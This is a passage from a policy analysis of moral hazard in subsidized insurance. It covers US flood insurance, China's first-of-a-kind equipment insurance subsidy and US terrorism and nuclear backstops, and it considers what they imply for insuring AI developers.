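Sale prices of Florida homes fell by nearly 13% where insurance premiums rose. Fabian notes that this agrees with a 2022 study by Georgic and Klaiber, which found that the program's discounts had raised house prices. Buyers will pay more for a house that is cheap to insure, so much of the benefit goes to whoever owns it when the subsidy begins. Later buyers gain less from the subsidy but can lose a lot when it ends. This may help explain why a discount Congress expected to be temporary has lasted more than fifty years.

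### Whether insured households take less care

*Effects of Risk-based Pricing Reform on Flood Insurance Uptake* (Gourevitch, Snyder and Kousky, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Laird and colleagues, which found that households tend to combine flood insurance with protection instead of substituting one for the other. Homeowners can protect against flood damage by raising the house, moving the furnace upstairs or sealing the basement. If insurance made people careless, insured households should do less of this work.

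This does not show that insurance makes people careful. Cautious people may both buy insurance and protect their homes. Wealthier people can more easily afford both, and a nearby flood may prompt a family to do both. The law can also require both, since a new house in a flood zone must meet stricter building standards and its owner may need insurance to get a mortgage.

Insured people can be more careful than uninsured people even if insurance makes everyone less careful. Suppose that, without insurance, 60% of cautious families and 20% of other families would protect their homes, and having insurance lowers each figure by 10 percentage points. If only the cautious families buy insurance, a survey would show that 50% of insured families protect their homes, compared with 20% of uninsured families.

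Insurance can also encourage protection directly. The federal policy pays up to $30,000 towards protecting a house that flooding has badly or repeatedly damaged, and some protective work lowers the premium. The evidence does not show how much of the pattern comes from these incentives and how much from the kind of people who buy insurance.

Changes in price provide a better test. Gourevitch and colleagues report that a 2023 study of earlier premium increases by Collier and others found no evidence that households that dropped their insurance protected their homes instead. If insurance had been the main reason these households left their homes unprotected, some should have started protecting them after dropping it. However, families that could not afford insurance may not have been able to afford the protective work either.

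Among households that kept their insurance, those whose prices rose took on more of the risk. *To Improve Is to Change?* (Ortega and Petkov, 2024) followed individual policies from 2019 to 2023. Risk Rating 2.0 raised the average price by 12% for people outside the flood zones who renewed, and they chose deductibles that were 12% larger. For owners of older houses in flood zones who had been on the subsidized rate and renewed, the average price fell by 32%, and they chose slightly smaller deductibles. Some owners of older houses on high ground had been paying far too much even at the subsidized rate. American farmers responded to prices in a similar way when they chose their coverage levels. A larger deductible encourages care but leaves a family with a larger bill after a flood.

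Many people also underestimate the danger. Ortega and Petkov cite a 2022 study by Wagner that found fewer than 60% of households in flood zones had insurance, even though the average premium was well below the expected loss. People who don't expect a flood are unlikely to spend money protecting their home, whether or not they have insurance.

### The cost of correct prices

Higher premiums also cause people to go without insurance. Gourevitch and colleagues divided zip codes into four equal groups by how much premiums would eventually rise. The table shows the change in the number of policies by October 2024, relative to the group with the smallest increases (up to 8%).

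| Eventual increase in premiums | Existing policies | New policies |
|---|---|---|
| 8% to 34% | −5% | −11% |
| 34% to 94% | −9% | −24% |
| More than 94% | −13% | −39% |

The number of existing policies may fall further, because many premiums are still rising towards the full price. The declines were steepest in poorer areas. Among zip codes with the largest premium increases, new policies fell by 60% in the poorest quarter and 32% in the richest, while existing policies fell by 17% and 10% respectively.

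Some of this decline is harmless. People would buy fewer new policies if they built fewer houses in dangerous places, which was one aim of the reform. Some customers may also have switched to private insurers. The federal program lost 224,000 residential policies between December 2021 and December 2023, while private insurers gained 75,000.

After earlier price increases, about a third of the households that did not renew their insurance had sold their homes, and some may have moved somewhere safer. But the homes that were sold were still at risk, and their new occupants were less likely to be insured.

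A family without insurance can take years to recover. Ronald Conley, whose home in eastern Kentucky flooded in 2022 and again in 2025, did not move back in until September 2026, according to ABC News' *Millions who need flood insurance the most don’t have it* (2026). He had relied on federal emergency housing, church groups and donations. Public aid to uninsured families offsets some of what the government saves on insurance subsidies.

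Ortega and Petkov estimate that the reform initially reduced the program's revenue by 3.7%, mainly because fewer people bought or renewed policies.

However, some owners would not buy flood insurance even if it were cheap. GAO estimates that 43% of properties in the mapped flood zones have flood insurance, compared with 2% elsewhere. The difference is mainly because many owners in the zones have to buy it. Some owners without it believe that ordinary homeowners insurance covers floods. Others expect more disaster aid than they would receive, and that expectation can itself cause moral hazard.

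### Whether moral hazard depends on income

García, a disaster recovery researcher at Texas A&M University, argues that federal flood insurance creates one moral hazard for the rich and another for the poor. Wealthy owners get cheap insurance for waterfront houses. Many poor families live in risky homes they can't afford to insure, protect or leave.

The article's evidence is mostly about losses and coverage, not behavior. By one estimate, more than 90% of households in low-income neighborhoods have too little insurance, and their uninsured flood losses often exceed 20% of their yearly income. García's research in Puerto Rico found that repeated rebuilding pushed families further into poverty. These findings do not show whether insurance changes the behavior of rich and poor households differently.

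An uninsured poor family pays for most of its own losses, so it already has a strong reason to prevent them, but it lacks the money to do so. The problem García describes among the poor is therefore not moral hazard in the usual sense. Charging such a family more for insurance would not help it raise the house or move.

There is better evidence that cheap insurance encouraged wealthier people to take risks. The old prices were too low for expensive houses, and in Florida building fell mainly in places with many second homes. But Fabian found no clear difference between richer and poorer neighborhoods there. In North Carolina, building fell mainly in richer neighborhoods, though Fabian attributes this more to new information about the risk than to moral hazard. Insurance purchases fell more in poor areas, which shows that higher prices are harder for poor households to afford, but not that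 those households had been less careful.

### Building rules, community discounts and repeated floods

As well as charging premiums, the program requires communities that join to enforce rules on land use and construction in the mapped flood zones, and FEMA visits them to check. These rules can make a new house safer even if its owner has full insurance, but they have done less to limit the number of houses. Fabian cites research showing that developers built 844,000 homes on flood-prone land over two decades. Nearly half of them were in Florida, where they made up about a fifth of all new housing.

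The rules' effectiveness depends on accurate flood maps. GAO estimates that about 13 million high-risk properties lie outside the mapped zones, many because the maps generally don't account for heavy rain. Local governments may also be reluctant to enforce strict rules, because new buildings bring in property tax while the federal government pays the flood claims.

The Community Rating System tries to encourage local governments to go beyond the minimum rules. Since 1990, it has given premium discounts, now between 5% and 45%, to residents of communities that do so. For example, a town can qualify by keeping flood-prone land open or telling residents about the risk.

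The discount rewards the community's efforts, but like other proportional subsidies it weakens each household's incentive to reduce its own risk. With a 25% discount, work that cuts the undiscounted premium by $800 saves the owner only $600. A fixed payment to each household would reward the community without weakening that incentive.

It is hard to tell whether the discounts reduce damage, because towns that join may already have been more careful than others. Towns also earn some credits for activities, such as public information, whose effect depends on whether residents respond.

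The program fails most clearly with houses that flood repeatedly. The law generally classes a house as a "severe repetitive loss" property after four claims of more than $5,000 each, or after two claims that together exceed the value of the building. García reports that these houses are about 1% of insured properties but have historically received nearly 30% of claim payments.

FEMA must raise premiums on these houses by 25% a year until they reach the full price. An owner paying a quarter of that price would take about seven years to reach it. In the meantime, the owner can rebuild in the same place after a flood and keep the same amount of cover, whereas a farmer's crop insurance guarantee shrinks after a bad harvest.

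FEMA also offers grants to raise or flood-proof houses, and governments sometimes buy the houses most at risk. Buyouts remove the risk permanently, but they can be slow, and García notes that waiting is hardest for families with little cash.

### Aid paid separately from the premium

GAO recommends charging everyone the full price and giving poorer households separate help from the federal budget. It estimated that discounted premiums would cost about $3.9 billion in 2023, while aid based on income would cost between $585 million and $2 billion in its first year, depending on how many people qualified. Congress could also see the cost when it approved the aid, rather than years later when a hurricane forced FEMA to borrow.

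How aid affects the care households take depends on how the aid works. GAO considers a household that earns $40,000 a year and faces a $900 premium. In one version, the household pays up to 1% of its income, or $400, and the government pays the rest. In another, the government pays 80% of the premium. The table adds a fixed $500 voucher and shows what would happen if protecting the home reduced the full premium to $600.

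| Type of aid | Household pays before the work | Household pays after the work | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $900 | $600 | $300 |
| Household pays up to 1% of its income | $400 | $400 | $0 |
| Government pays 80% | $180 | $120 | $60 |
| Fixed $500 voucher | $400 | $100 | $300 |

Of these designs, capping the premium at a share of income weakens the incentive to reduce risk the most, because the government keeps all the savings when a policyholder's risk falls. The same would be true of a program that capped a small company's AI insurance premium at a share of its revenue. The voucher, like other fixed-sum subsidies, preserves the incentive to reduce risk.

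Gourevitch and colleagues also support separate aid for low-income households. They say no research indicates that it would create moral hazard, but they call for more study. The lack of research is weak reassurance, especially about designs that would leave households with little or no reward for protecting their homes.

A household that would gain from protective work may not be able to afford it. Like the Wharton proposal for vouchers and loans, GAO's report suggests helping households pay for both premiums and protective work. This would cost more at first but could reduce flood damage and the need for aid in later years. GAO also suggests the government could refuse premium aid for houses that flood repeatedly, or require their owners to protect them first.

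A voucher could still encourage people to build in dangerous places if the owners of new houses could claim it. GAO's cost estimates cover only people who already have a federal policy on their main home. Limiting aid to this group would help existing residents without making new houses cheaper to insure, but it would exclude poor families who have never been able to afford a policy. A better rule might include all homes built before the aid began and exclude newer ones. Proposals to make the insurance more affordable for low-income buyers had stalled by September 2026, according to ABC News.

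## China's insurance subsidy for first-of-a-kind equipment

Since 2015, China has subsidized insurance for newly developed industrial machines, which its policymakers call first-set equipment. The insurance protects a manufacturer against defects in its own product, unlike crop and flood insurance, which protect people against the weather. It is therefore the closest existing model for subsidizing an AI developer's insurance. The rules are detailed, but there is little public evidence about how often the insured machines fail.

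### Why new machines are hard to sell

A power company buying a turbine might have to choose between a foreign model with a long track record and a new Chinese model that no one has used. If the new turbine fails, the plant could lose months of production, so the company has good reason to let another buyer try it first. If every buyer waits, the new turbine never gets a track record. Xinhua's *多措并举加大装备制造业自主创新力度* (2018) listed buyers' habitual reliance on foreign brands among four main obstacles to innovation by Chinese equipment makers.

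A maker can offer a warranty, but one from a small or struggling company may be worth little. Insurance makes the warranty more credible because an insurer pays for the repair.

Few makers could afford the insurance on their own. According to Xinhua's *首台(套)重大技术装备首批次新材料保险为科技创新市场化提供保障* (2024), makers of large electrical machinery earn a profit of 3.5% to 5.6% on sales, while a year's insurance costs 2% to 3% of the machine's price. On a machine that sells for 100 million yuan ($14.5 million), the profit would be 3.5 to 5.6 million yuan and three years of insurance would cost 6 to 9 million, so the maker would lose money unless it could raise its price. If the government pays 80% of the premium, the maker's share falls to between 1.2 and 1.8 million yuan.

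The government's national catalogue lists the types of equipment that qualify, including turbines, aircraft, surgical equipment and industrial robots. The scheme is thus an exception to the general lack of premium subsidies for Chinese robots.

### What the insurance covers

Under CPIC's standard quality policy for the national scheme, the maker buys the insurance, and the insurer pays when the maker has to repair, replace or take back a defective machine. A machine is defective if it does not meet the performance or technical specifications in the sales contract. The policy also covers related transport, expert assessment and legal costs.

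Customers still have a strong reason to avoid unreliable machines, because the policy does not pay for production lost while a machine is out of action. It also excludes failures caused by customers' mistakes in installing or operating the machine, which gives them a reason to be careful.

The quality policy does not cover injuries or damage to other property. Makers can insure against these separately, for example through China United's liability policy for Zhejiang's provincial version of the scheme. Another CPIC policy covers defects that appear during installation and testing.

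Some exclusions in CPIC's quality policy affect how carefully the maker works. The insurer does not pay for defects that the maker knew about, or could reasonably have foreseen, before it bought the policy, so a maker that knowingly sells a turbine with a cracked blade gets no payout. But a maker that tests less finds fewer defects, and the insurer may struggle to prove that it should have foreseen the ones it missed. This is especially hard to prove for new technology, because nobody has much experience of how it fails.

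The policy also excludes the cost of recalls. Suppose a maker has sold ten machines and learns that they share a faulty bearing. It would have to pay for a recall itself, so it may be tempted to wait for the bearings to fail and hope that the insurer will pay. The policy limits this temptation by requiring the maker to report any significant increase in danger, and the insurer can refuse to pay for a failure caused by a danger the maker did not report. Still, a policy that paid part of the cost of a recall would give the maker a better reason to act early.

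An AI developer could insure its model in much the same way, with a policy like Munich Re's. If the developer promised that its model would read 98% of invoices correctly and the model read only 90% correctly, the insurer would pay. Equipment makers and AI developers both design the products they insure and can do the most to prevent failures, so any moral hazard would affect the design.

However, AI models are harder to insure than industrial machines. An AI developer can send a faulty update to thousands of businesses on the same day, while a turbine maker may sell only a few of a new model each year. A turbine's contract specifies its output, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose AI model should do. Insurers would also find it difficult to exclude customers' mistakes from coverage, because a model's answers depend on the customer's instructions.

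### From the 2015 pilot to the 2026 rules

China announced the scheme on February 2, 2015, according to Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy. The state insurer PICC led a group of insurers that sold a common policy and handled claims together. The government extended the idea to new materials in 2017 and issued further notices on the equipment pilot in 2018 and 2019.

In May 2024, the industry ministry, the finance ministry and the financial regulator replaced all these notices with *关于进一步完善首台（套）重大技术装备首批次新材料保险补偿政策的意见* (2024). The reform gave makers more choice over which insurance to buy, how many machines to insure and for how long. It also introduced a total subsidy cap based on the equipment's value.

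| Feature | Pilot terms reported by Xinhua | Rules in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's share | 80% of the annual premium | Up to 80% of the premium actually paid |
| Limits | At most three years | A total based on the equipment's value, valid for five years |
| Premium | 2% to 3% of the machine's price | Negotiated, within rates filed with the regulator |
| Deductible | 200,000 yuan or 10%, whichever is higher | Negotiated |

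The 80% share and the five-year limit also appear in 工业和信息化部办公厅、财政部办公厅、金融监管总局办公厅's *关于组织实施2025年首台（套）重大技术装备保险补偿政策的通知* (2025). The 2026 rules keep both, according to a July 2026 notice from Shanghai's industry commission (上海市经济信息化委) on applying them in the city.

Some local governments run their own versions. Chongqing subsidized up to 80% of the premium for a maker's first three machines and capped the premium rate, according to 重庆市经济和信息化委员会's *关于修订2022年度重庆市首台（套）重大技术装备推广应用目录的通知* (2022).

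A limit on the premium rate can cap either what the insurer charges or how much of the premium the government subsidizes. Suppose the limit is 3% of a machine's price, but the machine is risky enough that insuring it should cost 5%. If the insurer may not charge more than 3%, the maker gains nothing from reducing the risk until the rate that matches the risk falls below 3%. The insurer would also lose money on the policy and might refuse to sell it. But if the insurer may charge 5% and the government subsidizes only the first 3%, the maker pays the other 2% itself, so it keeps the full saving from any work that brings the rate down to 3%.

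A maker must pay the whole premium before it can apply for the subsidy. Rosch suggested that this arrangement might lead American farmers to choose less coverage. The Chinese maker also can't be certain of receiving the full 80%, because the payment depends partly on that year's budget. Both features give the maker some reason to care about the full price of the insurance.

### How much of the benefit of care the maker keeps

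Under the pilot's standard deductible, a maker paid 10% of any loss above 2 million yuan. So, unlike an American farmer with a failing crop, it still gained 10% of any loss it could prevent after a serious failure.

Suppose better testing would prevent 1 million yuan of expected losses a year, all from failures large enough for the 10% share to apply. The maker would save 100,000 yuan through the deductible. It would save another 180,000 yuan only if the insurer noticed the improvement and cut the premium by the remaining 900,000, because the maker keeps a fifth of any cut. Even then, it would save 280,000 yuan in total, so it would have no financial reason to do the testing if it cost 500,000.

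The pilot's premium rates also varied little. Moving from the highest rate to the lowest would have cut the premium on a 100-million-yuan machine from 3 million yuan to 2 million. After the subsidy, the maker would have saved only 200,000 yuan a year.

The subsidy may also lead to smaller deductibles, as in American crop insurance, because makers can now negotiate their deductibles and the government pays up to 80% of the extra premium.

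### How a ceiling restores the incentive

With a ceiling, a maker receives 80% of its premium or the ceiling, whichever is smaller. Once the ceiling applies, the subsidy no longer grows with the premium and works like a fixed sum.

The firm in the earlier example has a $100 million risk. Its premium is $2 million a year without the safety work and $1 million with it, and the work costs $400,000.

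| Ceiling on the yearly subsidy | Firm's payment without the work | Firm's payment with the work | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $1.4 million | $600,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| $1.2 million | $800,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| $800,000 | $1.2 million | $200,000 | $1 million |
| $600,000 | $1.4 million | $400,000 | $1 million |

A ceiling of $600,000 applies whether or not the firm does the work, so the firm keeps the full $1 million saving. A ceiling of $1.2 million applies only if the firm skips the work, so the firm keeps only part of the saving, but the work is still worth doing. A ceiling of $1.4 million or more is too high to make the work worthwhile.

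China's ceiling applies to the five-year total, so its effect depends on how much insurance the maker expects to buy. Suppose two makers each have a ceiling of 10 million yuan, and a safer design would cut either one's premiums by a fifth.

| Five-year total | Large maker, old design | Large maker, safer design | Small maker, old design | Small maker, safer design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premiums | 25 million yuan | 20 million | 10 million | 8 million |
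| Subsidy | 10 million | 10 million | 8 million | 6.4 million |
| Maker pays | 15 million | 10 million | 2 million | 1.6 million |

The large maker keeps the whole 5 million yuan that the safer design saves. It has this incentive from the first year, before its allowance runs out, because any subsidy it doesn't use that year is available later. The small maker never reaches its ceiling and keeps only 400,000 of the 2 million yuan saved. The ceiling therefore does least to preserve the safety incentives of makers with few sales, which are also more likely to be judgment-proof.

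It is unclear how often the real ceiling limits the subsidy, because neither the 2025 nor the 2026 notice gives the share of the equipment's value that officials use to set it. Insuring one machine for five years at the pilot's rates would cost 10% to 15% of its price, so an 80% subsidy would come to 8% to 12% of the price. The ceiling would affect a maker with one machine only if it were lower than that. A maker that sells many machines would reach it sooner, since a single allowance covers all its products that meet the same catalogue entry, including improved versions.

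When the ceiling applies, it also limits the activity level, because a maker that has used up its allowance pays the full premium on each additional machine. The allowance depends on the machine's value rather than its premium, so a risky machine gets no larger an allowance than a safe one of the same price, whereas a riskier crop in the United States gets a larger subsidy.

### Tests before the subsidy

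To qualify, a maker must show that its machine meets the catalogue's technical requirements, using either a report from an accredited laboratory or a certificate from a customer. The laboratory is more independent, since a customer may want to help a supplier it depends on. But the customer has seen the machine in use and would bear the cost of lost production if it failed.

Either document shows that the machine performed as required when someone checked it, but not that it will last for ten years. The catalogue's requirements are also mostly about what a machine can do, and a more powerful turbine is not necessarily safer. An AI subsidy that required only high scores on capability tests would have the same weakness.

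The 2026 notice sets looser rules for space rockets, whose makers can submit a design summary or a review done before the rocket left the factory. This may be unavoidable, because a maker cannot fully test a rocket without launching it, but it weakens the check on a product whose failures can be very expensive.

The qualification also covers later versions of the machine, as long as they meet the same requirements. This avoids needless paperwork for small changes, such as a slightly better bearing in a turbine. But an update can substantially change an AI model's behavior, so tests of the original version might be weak evidence about the one customers use.

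### Accidents and past claims

A maker must declare that it has had no major quality, safety or environmental accident in the past three years, both when it seeks to qualify and when it applies for payment. This could be a strong incentive to prevent accidents. For example, a maker that receives 4 million yuan a year in subsidies could lose up to 12 million yuan over three years after a major accident, and its insurance would not replace that money. Makers with larger subsidies have more to lose, so the rule partly offsets the subsidy's effect on care.

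The rule has several weaknesses. The maker submits the declaration itself, so it has a reason to hide accidents. The notice does not define "major", and a machine that breaks down repeatedly without hurting anyone might not count. The rule also does not reward makers for preventing smaller failures. A large company could lose its subsidy for a good machine because of a fire at an unrelated factory.

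Makers must also report past insurance claims on their subsidized equipment, including the amounts paid and any claims still open. The insurer stamps the same form, which makes it riskier to leave out a claim. But the checklist that officials use to approve payments has no test for past claims, so a maker with many claims can apparently receive the same subsidy as a maker with none.

The 2026 notice has two provisions for making better use of this information, neither of which was in the 2025 notice. It tells makers of complete machines to send regular feedback to their parts suppliers. It also encourages makers to work with insurers and customers to collect information on use, quality and claims, and to use it to improve their designs. If makers do this, the insurance could make machines safer by helping designers learn from failures, even if it weakens makers' financial incentive to invest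 in safety.

### Prices and inspections

Both notices encourage insurers and makers to negotiate premiums according to the maturity of the technology, the complexity of the setting and past claims. A maker that adapts a proven turbine for an ordinary power station should therefore pay less than one with an untried design for a deep-sea platform. Under the 2024 reform, insurers must review their rates regularly and aim to cover their costs and make a small profit.

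Past claims are least useful for first-of-a-kind machines, which the scheme was created to help. If a maker has sold three machines and one has failed, the failure may reflect a bad design or bad luck, and by the time the insurer has enough data to tell which, the machine is no longer new. An insurer can learn more by inspecting the design and the factory.

CPIC's policy requires the maker to take reasonable precautions, and lets CPIC check whether it does and recommend improvements. If the maker does not meet its safety duties, CPIC can raise the premium or cancel the policy. Cancellation is the stronger threat, because the government may pay up to 80% of the premium increase. A maker that lost its insurance would also lose the subsidy, and perhaps its customers.

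### Checks for fraud

A subsidy paid as a share of the premium lets makers and insurers defraud the government by inflating the premium. Suppose an insurer charges 3 million yuan and secretly returns 1 million to the maker. The government refunds 2.4 million, so the maker ends up 400,000 yuan richer and the insurer keeps 2 million. To prevent this, insurers must use the terms and rates they filed with the regulator and may not change them through side agreements. Makers must submit bank records showing they paid the premium in full, though these might not reveal money the insurer returned later.

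Officials also look closely at sales between related companies. A maker could sell a machine to its own subsidiary at an inflated price to increase its allowance, or invent a failure and claim for the repair. The rules require a sale to a final user and exclude machines companies make for themselves. Officials must check whether the declared value is reasonable. A company that uses false documents to obtain the subsidy cannot apply for the industry ministry's related projects for three years.

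Most of these checks protect public money rather than the machine's users. A maker with an honest invoice and a real customer can pass all of them even if its machine is poorly designed.

### The loss of quality deposits

Buyers of industrial machines often hold back part of the price until the machine has worked properly for an agreed period. Suppose the buyer of a 100-million-yuan machine holds back 5 million. If the machine needs a 3-million-yuan repair and the maker refuses to do it, the buyer can use the money it held back to pay someone else for the repair. This gives even a judgment-proof maker something to lose, because the buyer already has the money.

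Under the 2024 reform, buyers should generally stop collecting these deposits on insured equipment. The yearly notices are more specific about who must comply. Under the 2026 notice, a maker that receives the subsidy should not take deposits from its own suppliers for insured parts, but it has to negotiate with the customers who buy its machines, and they may still insist on a deposit.

For a maker that would have honored its warranty anyway, the insurance weakens the incentive more than the loss of the deposit does. Without insurance, the maker would pay the full 3 million yuan for the repair. With the pilot's standard deductible, it would pay only 300,000 yuan, whether or not the buyer held a deposit. But the deposit discourages delay, since the maker must finish the repair to get its money. The deposit can also help pay for problems the insurance excludes, such as defects the buyer finds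 on delivery.

Makers have good reason to want the deposit eliminated. If borrowing costs 5% a year, getting 5 million yuan a year earlier is worth 250,000 yuan, about half of what the maker pays for a year's subsidized insurance at the pilot's rates. In 2018, Shandong Ruifeng, a maker of plastic additives, replaced its deposits with subsidized insurance under the related program for new materials, with its customers' agreement. Xinhua reported that this eased pressure on the company's cash and helped it win orders.

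A small deposit could preserve some of the incentive while tying up less cash. If the buyer held back only an amount equal to the insurance deductible, the maker could not avoid its share of a loss by refusing to pay.

### Sales, innovation and failures

The evidence that the scheme increased sales is mostly individual cases. In June 2022, PICC's Heilongjiang branch insured giant generating units for the Baihetan hydroelectric dam. Xinhua credits the insurance and the government's endorsement with giving cautious buyers the confidence to try new machines. But the dam's owner might have bought Chinese equipment without the insurance, and a report on successful policies would not include makers that bought insurance and still found no customers.

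The same branch agreed to insure a maker's first three machines before the first had passed its acceptance tests. This helps the maker sell sooner, but it means one design flaw could affect all three.

More sales could lead to more failures even if makers are as careful as before. The subsidy is available only for Chinese machines, and Global Trade Alert classifies it as harmful to foreign commercial interests. If a buyer chooses a new Chinese turbine over a foreign one with a long record, the risk of failure probably rises at first. Some of these failures may be worth accepting, since makers learn from them and may build better machines later.

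No known study examines whether the insurance led makers to innovate more. *Government intervention and firm innovation outputs* (Chen, 2022) studied listed companies in high-end equipment manufacturing from 2008 to 2019 and found that government support increased their innovation. However, that support was a separate program that certifies high-tech companies, so the result does not show how subsidized insurance affects innovation.

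There is even less public evidence on failures. PICC's Changsha branch paid 63.88 million yuan ($9.3 million) for damage to a large machine made by the heavy-equipment company Sany, after its experts visited the site more than 20 times. If the pilot's standard deductible applied, Sany would have paid about 7 million yuan itself, enough to give it a reason to prevent another failure. In a smaller case, PICC paid for repairs to a printing press that a company in Kunshan had sold in 2017. These cases show that insurers investigate and pay claims, but not whether the makers would have been more careful without insurance.

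There are no known public figures for claims as a share of premiums across the whole scheme. Such figures would be useful but hard to interpret, because high claims could mean that insured makers had become careless, that new machines are risky, or that insurers had charged too little.

Asia Insurance Review reported that China's National Audit Office had found three insurers involved in fraud over government incentives for strategically important projects. It is not clear whether any of these incentives were for first-set equipment.

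No one appears to have published a causal study of the scheme's effect on equipment failures. Researchers could follow makers that use up their allowance, since they then pay the full premium on new machines. If the subsidy makes makers less careful, machines they design after losing it should fail less often than similar machines from makers that still receive it. Researchers would have to account for the experience that makers gain as they sell more machines. The government already collects much of the necessary data through the claims histories on its application forms.

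## Government backstops for terrorism and nuclear accidents

China pays part of the premium for insuring new machines. American proposals for AI would mostly have the government pay for the largest losses instead. The United States already has such a backstop for terrorism, and a related arrangement for nuclear accidents.

### Why a free backstop is a subsidy

Suppose an AI company has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 million accident and a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 billion one. Its expected annual losses are $1 million and $10 million, so full private insurance would cost $11 million a year, leaving aside overheads. If the government promises to pay everything above $1 billion and charges nothing for it, the insurer expects to pay only $2 million a year and can charge that. The company in effect receives a subsidy of $9 million a year, even if the government pays nothing for decades.

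The table shows what the company saves if safety work halves the chance of the $10 billion accident.

| Who covers losses above $1 billion | Yearly cost without the work | Yearly cost with the work | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurer | $11 million | $6 million | $5 million |
| Government, free | $2 million | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Government, for a flat $9 million fee | $11 million | $10.5 million | $0.5 million |
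| Government, for a fee based on risk | $11 million | $6 million | $5 million |

The free backstop removes nine-tenths of the company's incentive to prevent the catastrophe but leaves its incentive to prevent the smaller accident unchanged, so the company may shift its safety budget towards preventing minor failures. Charging a flat fee ends the subsidy but doesn't restore the incentive, because the fee is the same however careful the company is.

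A judgment-proof company with $1 billion in assets and no insurance would also save just $0.5 million a year from the work, so the free backstop doesn't reduce its incentive to do it. The backstop weakens incentives more for a rich developer that could have paid most of the $10 billion itself.

American proposals favor backstops mainly because one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once, a risk that CSIS compares to terrorism or a pandemic. A premium subsidy would help customers pay for insurance but would not give insurers the money to survive such an event.

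### The US terrorism program

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies or charge far more for it. *Terrorism Insurance 2005* (Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan, 2005) reports that before the attacks, Chicago's O'Hare airport paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. Afterwards, insurers would sell it only $150 million, for $6.9 million a year, about 275 times as much per dollar of cover.

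Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to their business customers, and in return the government reinsures them without charging upfront, as Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther (2018) explain in *A Successful (Yet Somewhat Untested) Case of Disaster Financing*. The government pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies an attack as terrorism and insured losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance the program covers. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible, until total losses reach $100 billion in a year.

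Suppose an insurer with $1 billion in premiums receives $700 million in claims. It pays the first $200 million, which is its deductible, and a fifth of the remaining $500 million. The government pays the other $400 million. Above the deductible, each additional dollar of damage costs the insurer only 20 cents, so it has less reason to offer a discount to a customer whose concrete barriers would limit the damage from a very large bomb.

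The government recovers money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial insurance nationwide. If total losses are below an industry-wide threshold, it must collect 140% of what it spent. After larger attacks, some of the recovery is optional. This protects taxpayers, but the surcharge does not depend on each policyholder's precautions, so it does not reward care.

Congress meant the program to be temporary, and an early Cato Institute article describes a plan for the government to leave the market after three years. Lawmakers have since extended the program four times and made insurers bear more of the risk. Under the original terms, insurers' deductible started at 7% of premiums and rose to 15%, and the government paid 90% of losses above it. The program now expires at the end of 2027. *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026) reports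 that the Senate voted in September 2026 to extend it to 2034. The House had already passed a different version. No certified attack has triggered the program.

### Evidence of moral hazard

The July 2026 report *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, calls the terrorism program "a straight subsidy" and says there is evidence that it has created moral hazard. The AI insurer AIUC led the report.

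Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2011) found, in *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance*, that American insurers spread their risks much less widely in terrorism insurance than in ordinary property insurance, which has no federal backstop. Normally, an insurer would avoid covering too many buildings in the same part of Manhattan, because one attack could damage them all. Free federal reinsurance reduces how much the insurer would lose in such an attack, so it has less reason to avoid that concentration.

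Michel-Kerjan and Raschky call this "tentative evidence for moral hazard". Demand for terrorism insurance may also be concentrated in a few large cities, although they used data on both demand and supply to address this.

Price comparisons also suggest that the American cover was too cheap. Michel-Kerjan and Pedell (2006) found that the average American company paid less than half as much as German companies did for roughly comparable terrorism cover. They found this puzzling because many people would consider the United States the likelier target.

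Neither study shows that building owners took fewer precautions. Since the program has never paid a claim, researchers cannot compare the losses of careful and careless owners. Even insured owners also have reasons to protect a building, above all the lives of the people inside.

The finding about insurers is still relevant to AI. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies provide the models for more than 80% of deployments, so an insurer could easily have thousands of customers that depend on the same model. With a free backstop, the insurer would have less reason to limit the number of these customers or to ask how they would cope if the model failed.

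The subsidy may not lead many more companies to buy insurance. *Corporate Demand for Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther, 2010) studied 1,808 large American companies and found that price affected their purchases of terrorism insurance less than their purchases of property insurance. If large AI companies behave similarly, cheaper catastrophe cover would go mostly to companies that would have bought it anyway.

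### Britain's Pool Re

Britain set up its terrorism reinsurer, Pool Re, in 1993, after Irish Republican Army bombings in London led private reinsurers to stop covering terrorism. Unlike the American program, Pool Re charges insurers in advance. It has used the premiums to build a fund for claims, and it buys reinsurance from private companies. If the money runs out, the British Treasury lends it more, which Pool Re repays from later premiums. Pool Re pays the Treasury for this guarantee and has never had to use it.

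Pool Re has traditionally charged more for property in central London than in the countryside. This gives insurers and their customers some reason not to concentrate property where an attack is most likely, but it does not reward the owner of a London office for making it safer. Pool Re has also offered a modest discount for approved security measures. A 5% discount on a £20,000 premium, for example, would save £1,000 a year, which might pay for staff training but not for fitting a building with blast-resistant windows.

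No known study compares the precautions of British and American property owners. Pool Re's main advantage is that the price of catastrophe cover is visible before an attack. Private reinsurers can also compete more easily with a public reinsurer that charges premiums than with one that doesn't.

### The layers of the Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, American electricity companies were unwilling to build nuclear plants without protection from catastrophic losses. Congress provided it in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now has two layers of cover for harm to the public:

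- **Private insurance.** The operator of a large nuclear plant must buy $500 million of liability cover.
- **Payments from every operator.** If damages exceed $500 million, each operator owes up to about $158 million for every reactor it runs, plus a possible 5% surcharge. With about 94 reactors, this layer comes to about $15 billion. The estimate of about $13 billion from Trout and colleagues matches the limit before an inflation adjustment in 2023.

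The law caps the industry's liability at the total of the first two layers. For damage above that cap, it provides only that Congress will consider how to compensate victims, who therefore have no guarantee of full payment. Trout and colleagues nonetheless count the government as a third layer.

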